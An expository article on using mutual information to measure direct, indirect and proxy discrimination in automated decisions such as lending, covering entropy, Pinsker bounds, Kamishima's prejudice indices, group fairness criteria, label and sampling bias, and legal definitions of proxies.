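# Mutual information as a measure of direct and proxy discrimination

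## Measuring how much a decision reveals about a sensitive attribute

Mutual information, a quantity from the information theory Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Since the early 2010s, machine learning researchers have applied it to discrimination by automated decisions. If a bank's approvals and refusals reveal something about applicants' race or sex, then those decisions statistically depend on race or sex, and mutual information measures how strongly. The dependence may arise because the bank uses the attribute itself, or because it uses facts that vary with the attribute, such as an address in a segregated city.

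For example, a bank might use a statistical model to decide on loan applications. The sensitive attribute, S, is a characteristic the decision should not depend on without justification, here the applicant's sex. The features, X, are the other information the model may use, such as income, address and past debts. The target, Y, is the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, such as whether an earlier borrower repaid. The prediction, Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), is the model's output, or the approval or refusal that follows from it.

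Y is the class recorded in the data, and Ŷ is the class the model assigns. The two are easy to confuse, and *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012), an early and influential paper in this area, uses Y for both. If a bank's staff used to turn down people who deserved loans, and the model trains on those decisions, Y is already unfair, and the records alone will seldom show it. Ŷ also depends on the model, which can reduce, reproduce or increase the dependence on S present in Y.

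### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Withholding S from the model can do little to reduce discrimination. Kamishima and colleagues illustrate this with a comparison on US census records from Calders and Verwer (2010), *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*. In the records, about 30% of the men and 11% of the women have a high income, a gap of 0.19. Calders and Verwer trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats each feature as separate evidence about the class, to predict whether a person has a high income. The gap between men and women in *predicted* high incomes was 0.34 when the inputs included gender, and still 0.28 when they did not.

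The model enlarged the gap in the data, and deleting gender undid less than half of the enlargement. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the enlargement mainly to how few high-earning women the records contain. Only a third of the records are of women, and learning methods that favour general patterns tend to discard rare ones. The enlargement that remains after gender is deleted comes through other features. The records include occupation, marital status and weekly hours, all of which differ between men and women.

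The size of the effect depends on the model. In their own run on 16,281 of the census records, Kamishima and colleagues found that removing gender reduced the gap from 0.332 to 0.267 for naive Bayes, but only from 0.189 to 0.184 for logistic regression, which weighs the features jointly. Both logistic regression figures roughly matched the gap in the data. Accuracy hardly changed for either model, which suggests that the remaining features already supplied most of what gender had contributed.

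### Entropy and mutual information

The definition starts from entropy, the uncertainty in a variable:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

The sum runs over the possible values of S, and p(s) is the share of people with each value. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, natural logarithms give nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. If half the applicants are women, H(S) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If one applicant in a hundred belongs to a minority, H(S) is 0.081 bits, because guessing "majority" is right 99% of the time. For a variable with two values, H(p) means the entropy when one value has probability p.

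Some uncertainty about S usually remains for an observer who has learned the decision. Its average is the conditional entropy, H(S|Ŷ). Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

I(Ŷ;S) = H(S) − H(S|Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|S) = Σ p(ŷ,s) log [ p(ŷ,s) / (p(ŷ) p(s)) ]

The last form compares how often each combination of decision and group occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. Mutual information is symmetric and never negative, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a yes/no decision can reveal at most 1 bit. It is zero exactly when Ŷ and S are independent. *INFOFAIR* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) points out that for loan decisions, zero information is equivalent to equal approval rates in every group, which the fairness literature calls statistical or demographic parity. Kamishima and colleagues call this mutual information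 the "prejudice index".

Take two groups of equal size, and let the bank approve 60% of one and 40% of the other. Overall it approves half of all applicants, so H(Ŷ) is 1 bit. Within either group the uncertainty about the decision is H(0.6), or 0.971 bits. Hence

I(Ŷ;S) = 1 − H(0.6) ≈ 0.029 bits.

An observer who guesses the applicant's group from the decision alone will be right 60% of the time instead of 50%. The target in the census records reveals a similar amount about sex. A third of the people in the records are women, and 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so I(Y;S) is about 0.035 bits. These figures treat the shares as exact, but shares estimated from samples have sampling error.

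Conditional mutual information applies the same calculation within subgroups. One sorts people by a third variable C, computes the mutual information inside each class, and averages the results by class size:

I(Ŷ;S|C) = Σ p(c) Σ p(ŷ,s|c) log [ p(ŷ,s|c) / (p(ŷ|c) p(s|c)) ]

Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, give the example of asking whether income depends on sex among people who work the same number of hours a week. The answer can differ from the one for the whole population.

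Conditioning also makes it necessary to use separate symbols for the target, Y, and the prediction, Ŷ. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) expresses three common fairness criteria as quantities that should be zero. Independence requires I(Ŷ;S) = 0, so approval rates must match across groups. Separation requires I(Ŷ;S|Y) = 0, so approval rates must match both among people who would repay and among people who would not. Sufficiency requires I(Y;S|Ŷ) = 0, so people who received the same decision must repay at the same rate whatever their group. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, and that the bank predicts repayment perfectly. Ŷ then equals Y, so both conditional quantities are zero, but I(Ŷ;S) is 0.029 bits. The predictions therefore satisfy separation and sufficiency but not independence.

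### From bits to selection rates

A value of 0.029 bits, or 3% of the uncertainty about the applicant's group, corresponds to a selection-rate gap (the difference between two groups' shares of favourable decisions) of 20 percentage points. Few people would accept a gap that large in a lending audit, even though the value in bits looks negligible.

An inequality due to Mark Pinsker supplies the conversion. Add up the absolute differences between the actual probability of each combination of Ŷ and S and its probability under independence, and halve the sum. The result is the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality implies that mutual information, in nats, is at least twice the square of this distance, a relation that Vologdin and colleagues use to build a substitute measure with a fixed range. For two groups of equal size the distance is half the selection-rate gap. Writing Δ for the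 gap, that gives I ≥ Δ²/2, or

Δ ≤ √(2I), with I in nats.

In the worked example, the mutual information is 0.029 bits, or 0.0201 nats, so the limit on the gap is 0.201, almost exactly the true gap. The following values are for two groups of equal size with an overall approval rate of one half.

| Approval rates | Gap | I(Ŷ;S), bits | Limit √(2I) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% and 45% | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
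| 60% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.20 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.40 | 0.119 | 0.41 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.60 | 0.278 | 0.62 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 1.000 | above 1 |

Mutual information grows roughly with the square of the gap, so to cut a gap of 20 points to 10, the bank must remove about three quarters of the information. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, found the same curvature by simulating data with known degrees of discrimination, 10,000 people at a time. Mutual information understated discrimination in the middle of the range.

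The formula gives a ceiling, and the true gap can be well below it. If the bank approves 20% of one group and nobody in the other, the gap is again 20 points, but the information is 0.108 bits and the ceiling is 39 points. Finding the actual gap therefore requires the overall approval rate as well as the number of bits.

An upper bound on the selection-rate gap is still useful to someone who prepares data for others. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, proved that if a transformed version Z of an applicant's data carries little information about S, then every decision rule that uses only Z has a limited selection-rate gap. It was already known that processing Z further cannot add information about S, so I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(Z;S). They note that this alone implies nothing about selection rates, and a Pinsker-type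 inequality is needed to make the connection. Their bound is about twice as loose as √(2I) for small gaps between equal groups, because the proof uses the full absolute difference between two distributions where half would be enough. The bound also applies to an increasing function of the gap, as *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) stresses, so a user has to invert that function to get a figure in percentage points.

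### The effect of group size

Small values are much more misleading when the groups differ greatly in size. Suppose that 1% of applicants belong to a minority, and that the bank refuses all of them but approves half of everyone else. The overall approval rate is 49.5%, so H(Ŷ) is just under 1 bit. The uncertainty is 1 bit within the majority and zero within the minority, which gives a weighted average of 0.99 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.010 bits, a third of the value in the 60/40 example, even though the bank refuses every minority applicant.

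This is because mutual information averages over all applicants, and for 99 in every 100 of them the decision reveals almost nothing. The minority's small share also limits how high mutual information can be. If the bank refused the entire minority and approved the entire majority, the decision would identify everyone's group with certainty, but the mutual information would still be only H(S), or 0.081 bits.

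Applying Pinsker's inequality to each group separately gives a limit that allows for size. If π is one group's share of the population,

Δ ≤ √( I / (2π(1−π)) ), with I in nats.

When the groups are equal in size (π = 0.5), this bound reduces to √(2I). For the excluded minority, it gives an upper limit of 59 points, and the true gap is 50. Someone who mistakenly used the equal-groups formula would conclude that the gap was at most 12 points.

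A rule that sets a single threshold guarantees less when one group is small. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) requires the information about S to stay below a chosen ε and treats this as a relaxed form of parity. With ε at 0.01 nats, the formula guarantees a gap of at most 14 percentage points between groups of equal size, but only 71 points when one group is 1% of the population. Other measures of dependence have the same weakness. *FairSplit* (2026) derives a limit from HSIC, a measure built on covariances, and that limit also depends on the shares of the smallest groups.

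Žliobaitė considers this a serious weakness of mutual information and advises against using it to quantify discrimination. In one of the survey's simulated settings, 90% of people belong to the protected group and 90% of decisions are favourable. The most a bank can discriminate against the protected group in this setting is to approve everyone else and 89% of that group, which gives a mutual information of 0.016 bits. But the plain selection-rate gap is also small, at 11 percentage points. Žliobaitė prefers to divide the gap by the largest gap possible at the overall approval rate, which gives this case the maximum score of 1. That score is debatable, since 89% of the protected group still get loans. The excluded minority is a stronger case against mutual information, because the plain gap there is large while the mutual information is not.

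Rescaling helps only with the right divisor. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) warn that raw values are not generally comparable across fairness criteria, and suggest dividing by the entropy of the outcome. For the excluded minority, that division leaves the figure at 1%. Dividing by the entropy of the sensitive attribute, H(S), raises it to 12%, against 3% in the 60/40 example, which at least ranks the two cases correctly. Reporting the approval rates and group sizes next to the mutual information in bits is simpler and harder to misread.

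### Comparison with a correlation coefficient

For two groups and a yes/no decision, correlation is zero in exactly the cases where mutual information is zero, so mutual information adds nothing as a test for *any* dependence. With scores, it can detect dependence that correlation misses. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) notes that equal group averages amount to independence for a binary decision but not for a continuous prediction. Suppose a bank gives every man a credit score of 0.5, half of the women 0 and the other half 1. The averages are equal and the correlation is zero. But with equal numbers of men and women, the mutual information is one full bit, because the score identifies every applicant's sex. This dependence can affect who is approved, since a pass mark of 0.6 admits half the women and no men, while a pass mark of 0.4 admits half the women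 and all the men.

Mutual information can also be used with many categories. It is the only one of the nine measures in Žliobaitė's comparison table that applies directly to binary, categorical and numerical variables, for both the sensitive attribute and the decision. Selection-rate gaps compare two groups at a time, so ten ethnic groups require 45 comparisons. Mutual information gives one figure for all ten groups, even when the outcome has several grades.

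The groups can also be defined by a combination of attributes. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with job offers that go equally often to men and women, and equally often to each of two races, while two of the four combinations of race and sex do worse than the others. Suppose the four combinations are equally common, and the approval rates are 60% for two of them and 40% for the other two, with each sex and each race including one combination at each rate. The decision then carries no information about sex alone or race alone, but 0.029 bits about the pair. However, zero information about the combination does guarantee zero information about each attribute.

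Mutual information, unlike a correlation coefficient, has no sign. If the two groups in the 60/40 example are swapped, so that the bank now favours the one it used to disfavour, the result is still 0.029 bits. Swapping approvals and refusals does not change it either. Žliobaitė points out that discrimination presupposes that some outcomes are better than others, such as an interest rate of 3% rather than 5%. Mutual information does not depend on that order, because the rates serve only as labels. With ten groups, it does not identify which of them pays more.

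## Direct, indirect and latent dependence: the definitions

Decisions can depend on S directly or through features that vary with it. Kamishima and colleagues defined these two cases separately in a 2011 workshop paper and again in the 2012 paper. Both papers also define a third case, in which the features carry information about S but have no effect on decisions. Their way of measuring the three cases is still in use, and the framework that Monnier and colleagues published in 2026 builds on it.

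### Three kinds of prejudice

Kamishima and colleagues use the word "prejudice" for statistical dependence on S, which implies nothing about anyone's attitudes.

Direct prejudice means that the model uses S. A model without access to S gives people with identical features X the same chance of each prediction, so I(Ŷ;S|X) = 0. If this quantity is positive and X includes every other input, the model must be using S.

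Indirect prejudice is any dependence between the prediction and S, so I(Ŷ;S) > 0. Kamishima and colleagues illustrate it with two equations:

Ŷ = X + ε₁ and S = X + ε₂

The two ε terms are unrelated noise. Ŷ and S both depend on X, so they are correlated, strongly if there is little noise. Among people with the same X, only the noise differs, so Ŷ gives no information about S. The model therefore has indirect prejudice but no direct prejudice.

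Latent prejudice is dependence between the features and S, so I(X;S) > 0. In the example for this case, the features have two unrelated parts, X₁ and X₂:

Ŷ = X₁ + ε₁ and S = X₂ + ε₂

S can be inferred from X₂, but the prediction uses only X₁, so I(Ŷ;S) = 0. The paper mistakenly defines X as the sum X₁ + X₂. Among people with the same sum, a high X₁ means a low X₂, so Ŷ and S would be dependent given X. The example works if X is the pair (X₁, X₂). Kamishima and colleagues note that training on such data might break some rules even when S does not affect the outcome, but that few laws require removing latent prejudice.

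Calling I(Ŷ;S) "indirect" dependence is misleading because it also captures direct use of S. Suppose a bank reads the applicant's sex from the form, approves every man and rejects every woman, and none of its other data vary with sex. With equal numbers of men and women, I(Ŷ;S) is one bit, although the influence is entirely direct. I(Ŷ;S) measures proxy bias, the dependence that arises through features correlated with S, only when the model does not use S.

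### The normalised index

Kamishima and colleagues also define a normalised version of their prejudice index, I(Ŷ;S):

NPI = I(Ŷ;S) / √(H(Ŷ) H(S))

Dividing I(Ŷ;S) by H(S) gives the share of uncertainty about the group that knowing the decision removes. Dividing it by H(Ŷ) gives the share of uncertainty about the decision that knowing the group removes. The NPI is the geometric mean of these two shares and ranges from 0 to 1.

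Normalising gives only limited help with small groups. For the bank that excludes a 1% minority, the two shares are 12% and 1%, so the NPI is 3.5%, close to the 2.9% for the bank with approval rates of 60% and 40%. Hertweck and Räz (2022), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, divide by H(S) alone, which gives 12% for the first bank. They concede that nobody has settled what a value between 0 and 1 means philosophically.

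The index can also understate the dependence in actual decisions, because it is calculated as if each prediction were drawn at random from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives every man a 60% probability of repaying and every woman 40%. With equal numbers of men and women, the index is 0.029 bits. But a bank that approves everyone above 50% will approve all the men and none of the women, so its decisions contain one bit of information about sex. An auditor should therefore compute the information from the decisions that people receive.

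### Which Y?

Kamishima and colleagues write Y for both the target and the prediction, but the Y in their prejudice index is the model's output, Ŷ, because their first equation obtains the distribution of Y from the model. They compare the output with the recorded labels using a separate "underestimation index", which measures how far the joint distribution of output and S differs from the distribution in the training data. That index would detect the enlarged income gap in the census example.

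Later papers differ on whether the definition refers to the labels or the model's predictions. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* presents indirect prejudice as dependence between the labels and the protected attribute S. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, describes it as information between S and the predictions. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey that found only four uses of the index or its normalised form as a measure of indirect discrimination, also refers to predictions. The definition must refer to predictions, because Kamishima and colleagues reduce the index by changing the model, which cannot alter the dependence between S and labels already recorded.

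### A postcode that decides approval

Suppose a city has two postcodes, north and south, and two groups of equal size. Ninety per cent of one group live in the north, and ninety per cent of the other live in the south. A bank decides by postcode alone, approving every applicant from the north and none from the south.

Before learning the postcode, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about an applicant's group. Afterwards H(0.9) = 0.469 bits remain, so

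I(X;S) = 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits.

The bank approves 90% of one group and 10% of the other. The decision carries the same information about S as the postcode, so I(Ŷ;S) is also 0.53 bits. Everyone in a postcode gets the same decision, so the direct measure, I(Ŷ;S|X), is 0.

### Latent dependence as an upper limit

In the postcode example, the decision reveals as much about S as the features do. It could not reveal more. The proof uses the chain rule, which states that the information two variables jointly carry about S equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. The order does not matter:

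I(S;X,Ŷ) = I(S;X) + I(S;Ŷ|X) = I(S;Ŷ) + I(S;X|Ŷ)

Rearranging gives

I(Ŷ;S) = I(X;S) + I(Ŷ;S|X) − I(X;S|Ŷ).

For a model that does not use S, the direct term I(Ŷ;S|X) is zero. The subtracted term is never negative. Hence

I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(X;S).

I(X;S) exceeds I(Ŷ;S) by I(X;S|Ŷ), the information the features still give about S once the decision is known. This gap can be large. If the bank instead approves a random 70% of applicants from the north and 30% from the south, the approval rates for the two groups are 66% and 34%, and I(Ŷ;S) falls to 0.075 bits. I(X;S) stays at 0.53 bits, seven times as much. So latent dependence is a poor estimate of how much a given model discriminates, but it limits how much any model using only those features can discriminate.

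The inequality also provides a test. If the decisions contain more information about S than the features do, the model must be using either S itself or a feature missing from the auditor's data. Passing the test proves little, because a model can use S and still stay below the limit.

The limit holds only if X stands for all the features together. Suppose a lender has 101 yes/no facts about each applicant, each of which matches the applicant's group 55% of the time, independently of the others within each group. One such fact carries only 0.007 bits of information about the group, so checking features one at a time would find almost nothing. But someone who guesses the group by majority vote over all 101 facts will be right about 84% of the time, so together the facts carry at least 0.37 bits.

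### The blind spot of the direct measure

A positive I(Ŷ;S|X) shows that the model uses S, but the model can also use S when I(Ŷ;S|X) is zero. For example, a bank might ignore postcodes, read S directly, and approve only one group. The table gives the result for this bank in cities with different degrees of segregation, again with equal groups.

| Postcode matches group | Latent: features and S, bits | Direct: prediction and S, given features, bits | Total: prediction and S, bits |
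| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The bank's rule and its applicants' outcomes are the same in every row, but the direct measure falls from one bit to zero because I(Ŷ;S|X) cannot exceed H(S|X), the uncertainty about S that remains once the features are known. The measure compares people who have the same features but belong to different groups, and a fully segregated city has no such people.

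The problem is worse when there are many features, because hardly any two people match on all of them. In such data, the direct measure can be near zero whether or not the model uses S. To test whether it does, someone has to run the model with S changed and the other inputs held fixed, including in combinations that never occur in the records. Without access to the model, nobody can tell whether a bank uses S or a perfect substitute for it.

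### Independence, separation and sufficiency

None of the three prejudice measures depends on whether the prediction is correct. The group fairness criteria separation and sufficiency do, because they include the target, Y. Independence is the absence of indirect prejudice. Hertweck and Räz call I(Ŷ;S), I(Ŷ;S|Y) and I(Y;S|Ŷ) the independence, separation and sufficiency "gaps", which measure how far a model is from meeting each criterion.

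*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* gives four hiring examples that show how the criteria differ. Each example has two groups of equal size, and half of all applicants are qualified. All values are in bits.

| Who is qualified, and whom the firm hires | Target and S | Independence gap | Separation gap | Sufficiency gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
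| Qualification unrelated to group; firm hires one group only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qualification matches group 90% of the time; firm hires exactly the qualified | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Qualification matches group 90% of the time; firm hires by lottery | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Qualification unrelated to group; firm hires the qualified from one group and the unqualified from the other | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

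The firm that hires one group only is about as discriminatory as a firm can be, yet it satisfies sufficiency. Everyone with the same decision belongs to the same group, so again there is nobody from another group to compare them with. The firm that hires the unqualified from one group satisfies independence because it hires half of each group, so hiring rates alone would not reveal the discrimination.

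The chain rule connects all the columns. Applied to the information that Ŷ and Y jointly carry about S, it gives

I(S;Ŷ,Y) = I(S;Ŷ) + I(S;Y|Ŷ) = I(S;Y) + I(S;Ŷ|Y).

The independence gap plus the sufficiency gap equals I(Y;S) plus the separation gap. Hertweck and Räz call I(Y;S) the "legacy" term because it reflects the world as recorded and the choice of model doesn't affect it. The criteria conflict when this term is positive.

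Independence and sufficiency can never hold together in that case. The left-hand side would be zero and the right-hand side positive.

When two groups differ in how often a yes/no target is "yes", independence and separation can both hold only if the predictions are unrelated to the target. Suppose a bank approves a share *a* of the people who would repay and a share *b* of those who would not. Separation requires each share to be the same in both groups. If a proportion *p* of a group would repay, the group's approval rate is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Independence requires the approval rates to match, and when *p* differs between the groups, they match only if *a* = *b*, which makes approval unrelated to repayment. The hiring lottery is an example.

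For a yes/no target and a yes/no decision, if repayment rates differ between groups, separation and sufficiency can both hold only when the model is always right or always wrong. Under separation, the model approves the same fraction *a* of applicants who would repay, and the same fraction *b* of those who would not, in every group. Among approved applicants, the odds of repayment are then *a*/*b* times the odds in the group as a whole, so they differ between groups, violating sufficiency, unless *a* or *b* is 0. The same reasoning for refused applicants requires *a* or *b* to be 1. Both conditions hold only if one fraction is 0 and the other is 1.

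If a model satisfies separation, its independence gap and sufficiency gap must add up to the legacy term, I(Y;S). *A Unified View* reports that this term is 0.037 bits for income and sex in the census records. In its experiment, a neural network trained with penalties on all three gaps had a sufficiency gap of 0.037 bits, while its independence and separation gaps were zero to three decimal places. The argument above suggests that the network reached those zeros by losing much of its ability to predict income.

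*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether the groups' base rates (their shares of positive targets) differ before enforcing or relying on independence. This is sound advice, but it doesn't cover what to do if they differ. If records show that 60% of one group and 40% of another repaid, I(Y;S) is 0.029 bits whether the lenders kept bad records, the sample was skewed, or the groups really differed, even though the case for independence is quite different in each situation.

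### Biased labels

Label bias means that recorded outcomes are inaccurate in different ways for different groups. In *How to be fair?* (2024), Favier, Calders and colleagues cite an American health care algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had gone to black patients than to white patients with the same needs, so black patients were on average sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

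There is a strong case for requiring independence here if the groups are truly alike, because all of I(Y;S) is then label error, and a model with I(Ŷ;S) > 0 repeats that error. Separation and sufficiency do not prevent this, because a model that perfectly reproduces the faulty labels satisfies both.

But independence corrects only the totals. A hospital could equalise the rates by selecting the wrong black patients, and Favier and colleagues warn that doing so may lead even further from a fair result. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) shows that other constraints can do better. It considers records that wrongly list some qualified members of one group as unqualified. The best possible classifier accepts the people who are truly qualified, so on the faulty labels it appears to accept unqualified members of that group and violates separation. It still satisfies equal opportunity, the half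 of separation that compares only people with positive labels, because those labels are all correct. The paper proves that under certain conditions, training with the equal opportunity constraint recovers the best classifier. Reweighting the data also works well in this setting, but independence does not.

The assumption that the groups are truly alike can also be false, and sometimes the records can refute it. Favier and colleagues construct an example with 63 men and 37 women, in which 71% of the men and 27% of the women have a favourable outcome. Every man with a doctorate has a favourable outcome and no man with only a bachelor's degree does. This leaves no room for random relabelling among the men, so their true rate must be 71%. Among women with doctorates, two thirds have a favourable outcome, so at least two thirds of the women's true favourable labels must have survived. The women's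 true rate is therefore at most 41%, which is below the men's 71%.

So label bias alone could have produced these records if men and women with the same degree do equally well and a third of the women's favourable labels were lost, but not if men and women do equally well overall. Correcting the labels then shrinks the gap from 44 percentage points to 31. Requiring independence would remove the remaining 31 points, which needs a justification other than label bias. The calculation assumes that the chance of relabelling depends only on sex and the true outcome, so it would fail if assessors were harsher on women with doctorates than on other women.

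Label bias is hard to detect outside such constructed examples. Kamishima and colleagues group it with biased sampling as "negative legacy". They suggest collecting a small set of fairly labelled cases and using it to correct the rest.

### Biased sampling

With selection bias, each record may be accurate but the sample is unrepresentative. Favier and colleagues suspect it in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The administration's model rated people without Dutch nationality as riskier. Its training data relied heavily on tips from citizens, who may well have been quicker to report foreigners. Fraud by Dutch nationals would then be missing from the records.

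Dependence in such data can be an artefact, and forcing it to zero can create a new disparity. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people with steady jobs, of whom 90% repay loans, and 100 without, of whom 10% repay. A bank that approves everyone with a steady job approves half of each group, so its decisions satisfy independence. Now suppose half the repayers in the second group are missing from the records. The records then include 55 people from that group with steady jobs and 95 without. In these records, the same rule approves only 37% of the second group.

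To bring this up to 50%, the bank would have to approve about a fifth of the second group's applicants without steady jobs. In the actual population, it would then approve about 61% of the second group and 50% of the first. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that if selection works against one group but not the other, even the truly fair model will usually show a gap on the biased data, however many records there are.

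Leaving the data uncorrected is also risky. The second group's repayment rate is 33% in the records instead of 50%, so a model that uses group membership will learn that the group's members are worse risks. Pushing the model towards independence at first reduces this error but then overcorrects. Counting each of the second group's recorded repayers twice would restore the true rates, but the bank would have to know that half of the group's repayers were missing. Favier and colleagues point out that many different selection processes could have produced the same data, and the data alone cannot identify the right one.

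### Real differences between groups

Finally, suppose the records are accurate and complete, and the groups still differ. In *Fairness in Supervised Learning*, Ghassami, Khodadadian and Kiyavash (2018) reject independence for this case because even a perfect predictor violates it. They argue that an employer who enforces it may have to hire a less qualified person from a smaller group. Their example mistakenly has the employer hire equal *numbers* from each group, whereas independence requires equal *rates*. The objection still holds with equal rates if the groups' qualification rates differ. Ghassami et al. prefer separation, under which equally qualified people have equal chances of being hired.

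That argument takes the difference in qualifications as given. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) examine how it arose. They distinguish people's potential at birth, the abilities they go on to develop, and the measurements a decision-maker has. A difference between groups can arise when abilities are measured, which is measurement bias, or when potential develops into abilities, which they call life's bias.

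In a loan example borrowed from Reuben Binns, women repay less often than men according to the records. This could be measurement bias, if lenders let men pay late without recording it. Or the records could be accurate and the difference could come from life's bias, if more women than men are single parents and find repayment harder. The women are no more responsible for unequal social structures than for unequal record-keeping, so if the record-keeping is a reason to equalise approvals, the social structures seem to be one too.

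However, not every difference that arises after birth is unjust. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of parents reading bedtime stories to their children, which may be more common in some cultures than in others and which some philosophers regard as a blameless source of inequality. They also consider a genetic disease that is more common in one population. Extra screening for that population treats the groups differently, but most people would call it fair. Which differences count as unjust depends on one's theory of justice and cannot be calculated from I(Y;S).

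Their rule is that independence should hold if and only if the groups have equal potential at birth and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has made them differ. They then give two counterexamples to it, and conclude that knowing whether the differences are just is not enough to decide whether to enforce independence. Lending shows why one might agree. If single parents default more often because childcare is expensive, equalising approval rates does not make childcare cheaper, and some of the extra borrowers will be unable to repay their loans.

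## When a feature counts as a proxy: conceptual analysis and legal tests

Most answers on a loan application carry a little information about the applicant's race or sex. If every correlated feature counted as a proxy, nearly every model would discriminate by proxy, and the term would not help distinguish between models. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys the definitions that lawyers and computer scientists use and breaks them down into a few relationships between a feature, the sensitive attribute S and the prediction Ŷ. For a bank that uses postcodes, the main ones are as follows.

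| Element | Meaning for the bank | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | Postcodes predict race | Measure the information between postcode and race |
| Use | Postcodes affect decisions | Change the postcode, keep the other inputs fixed, and rerun the model |
| Bottom-line impact | Decisions differ by race | Measure I(Ŷ;S) |
| Consequential use | The use of postcodes causes that difference | Blank out the postcodes and see whether I(Ŷ;S) falls |
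| Capacity-induced use | The model uses postcodes because they predict race | Retrain on data in which postcodes don't predict race, and see whether the model still uses them |

These elements can occur separately. A bank may hold surnames that reveal ethnicity but ignore them, which is capacity without use. An insurer may use postcodes only to estimate flood risk, in a city where one group lives by the river. Capacity, use and impact are all present, but the insurer would use the postcodes in the same way if the groups were evenly spread.

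Latent dependence, I(X;S), measures the capacity of all the features together to predict S, and I(Ŷ;S) measures the bottom-line impact. Neither shows why a model uses a feature. Tschantz treats every element of proxy discrimination as a matter of degree and finds no subset of these elements that is clearly both necessary and sufficient for it.

### Why correlation is not enough

Tschantz's best counterexample is a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele, which a doctor uses to predict sickle cell anaemia. The allele is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the result also predicts race. But it seems odd to call the test a proxy for race when the allele causes the disease. Suppose two groups are equal in size, and 8% of one group and nobody in the other carry the allele. The result then carries 0.041 bits of information about group membership, which is more than a bank's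 decisions carry if it approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other. A rule that limited this information strictly enough to prohibit the bank's decisions would therefore also prohibit the test.

Tschantz mentions a fix, due to Kraemer and colleagues, that counts a feature as a proxy for S only if S predicts the target better than the feature does. Under this rule, the sickle-cell test does not count as a proxy for race, because the allele predicts the disease far better than race does. Conditional mutual information supports the same conclusion. Once the genotype is known, race should add almost no information about the disease, so I(Y;S|X) is near zero, while the genotype still adds a great deal even when race is known.

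A feature can also be uncorrelated with S and still form a proxy when combined with another feature. Tschantz gives the example of the language people speak at home, which predicts whether they are immigrants much better once one knows which country they live in. Suppose two countries have equal populations, 10% of the residents of each were born in the other, and everyone speaks the language of their birthplace. Half of all residents then speak each language, and 10% of the speakers of either one are immigrants, the same share as in the whole population. Language alone therefore carries zero bits of information about immigrant status, but language and country together identify every immigrant and carry 0.469 bits. Country alone also carries zero bits, so an auditor who checks features one at a time will clear both.

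The correlation also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool that is sold worldwide but has most of its users in Atlanta. The tool uses a feature that has no correlation with S worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. All four figures are correct, so somebody has to decide which one matters. Checking every subpopulation doesn't help, because with enough of them some will show a correlation by chance. Tschantz calls this risk "proxy fishing".

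Correlation is not strictly necessary either. A landlord may turn away people with a certain accent because they falsely believe it marks them as members of a minority. The accent carries no information about S in any real population, yet the landlord is plainly trying to discriminate. One can compute mutual information from the landlord's beliefs instead of the population, but as Tschantz notes, bigots could then make a feature a proxy just by believing that it indicates S.

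Mutual information also doesn't account for practical limits on what the model can compute. If S is the product of two numerical features, the pair determines S completely, but a model that can only add weighted features may make little use of that information because it can't multiply the two.

### Proxies computed inside a model

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, address some of these problems by examining how a model uses a feature. Their example is a city with two mostly white postcodes, w₁ and w₂, and two mostly black ones, b₁ and b₂. One bank lends to people in w₁ and w₂. Another lends to people in w₁ and b₁, perhaps because those are suburbs. Both banks use postcodes, which predict race, but only the first sorts people by race.

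The definition therefore applies to components of the model, meaning any quantity the model computes on the way to its output. A component whose value is U counts as proxy use if U is strongly associated with S and influences the output.

Datta and colleagues measure association in both directions:

d(U,S) = 1 − [H(U|S) + H(S|U)] / H(U,S)

H(U,S) is the joint entropy of U and S. The numerator is the uncertainty about the component given the group plus the uncertainty about the group given the component. The expression simplifies to I(U;S)/H(U,S), which is mutual information normalised by a different divisor from the one in Kamishima and colleagues' index. It equals 0 when U and S are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

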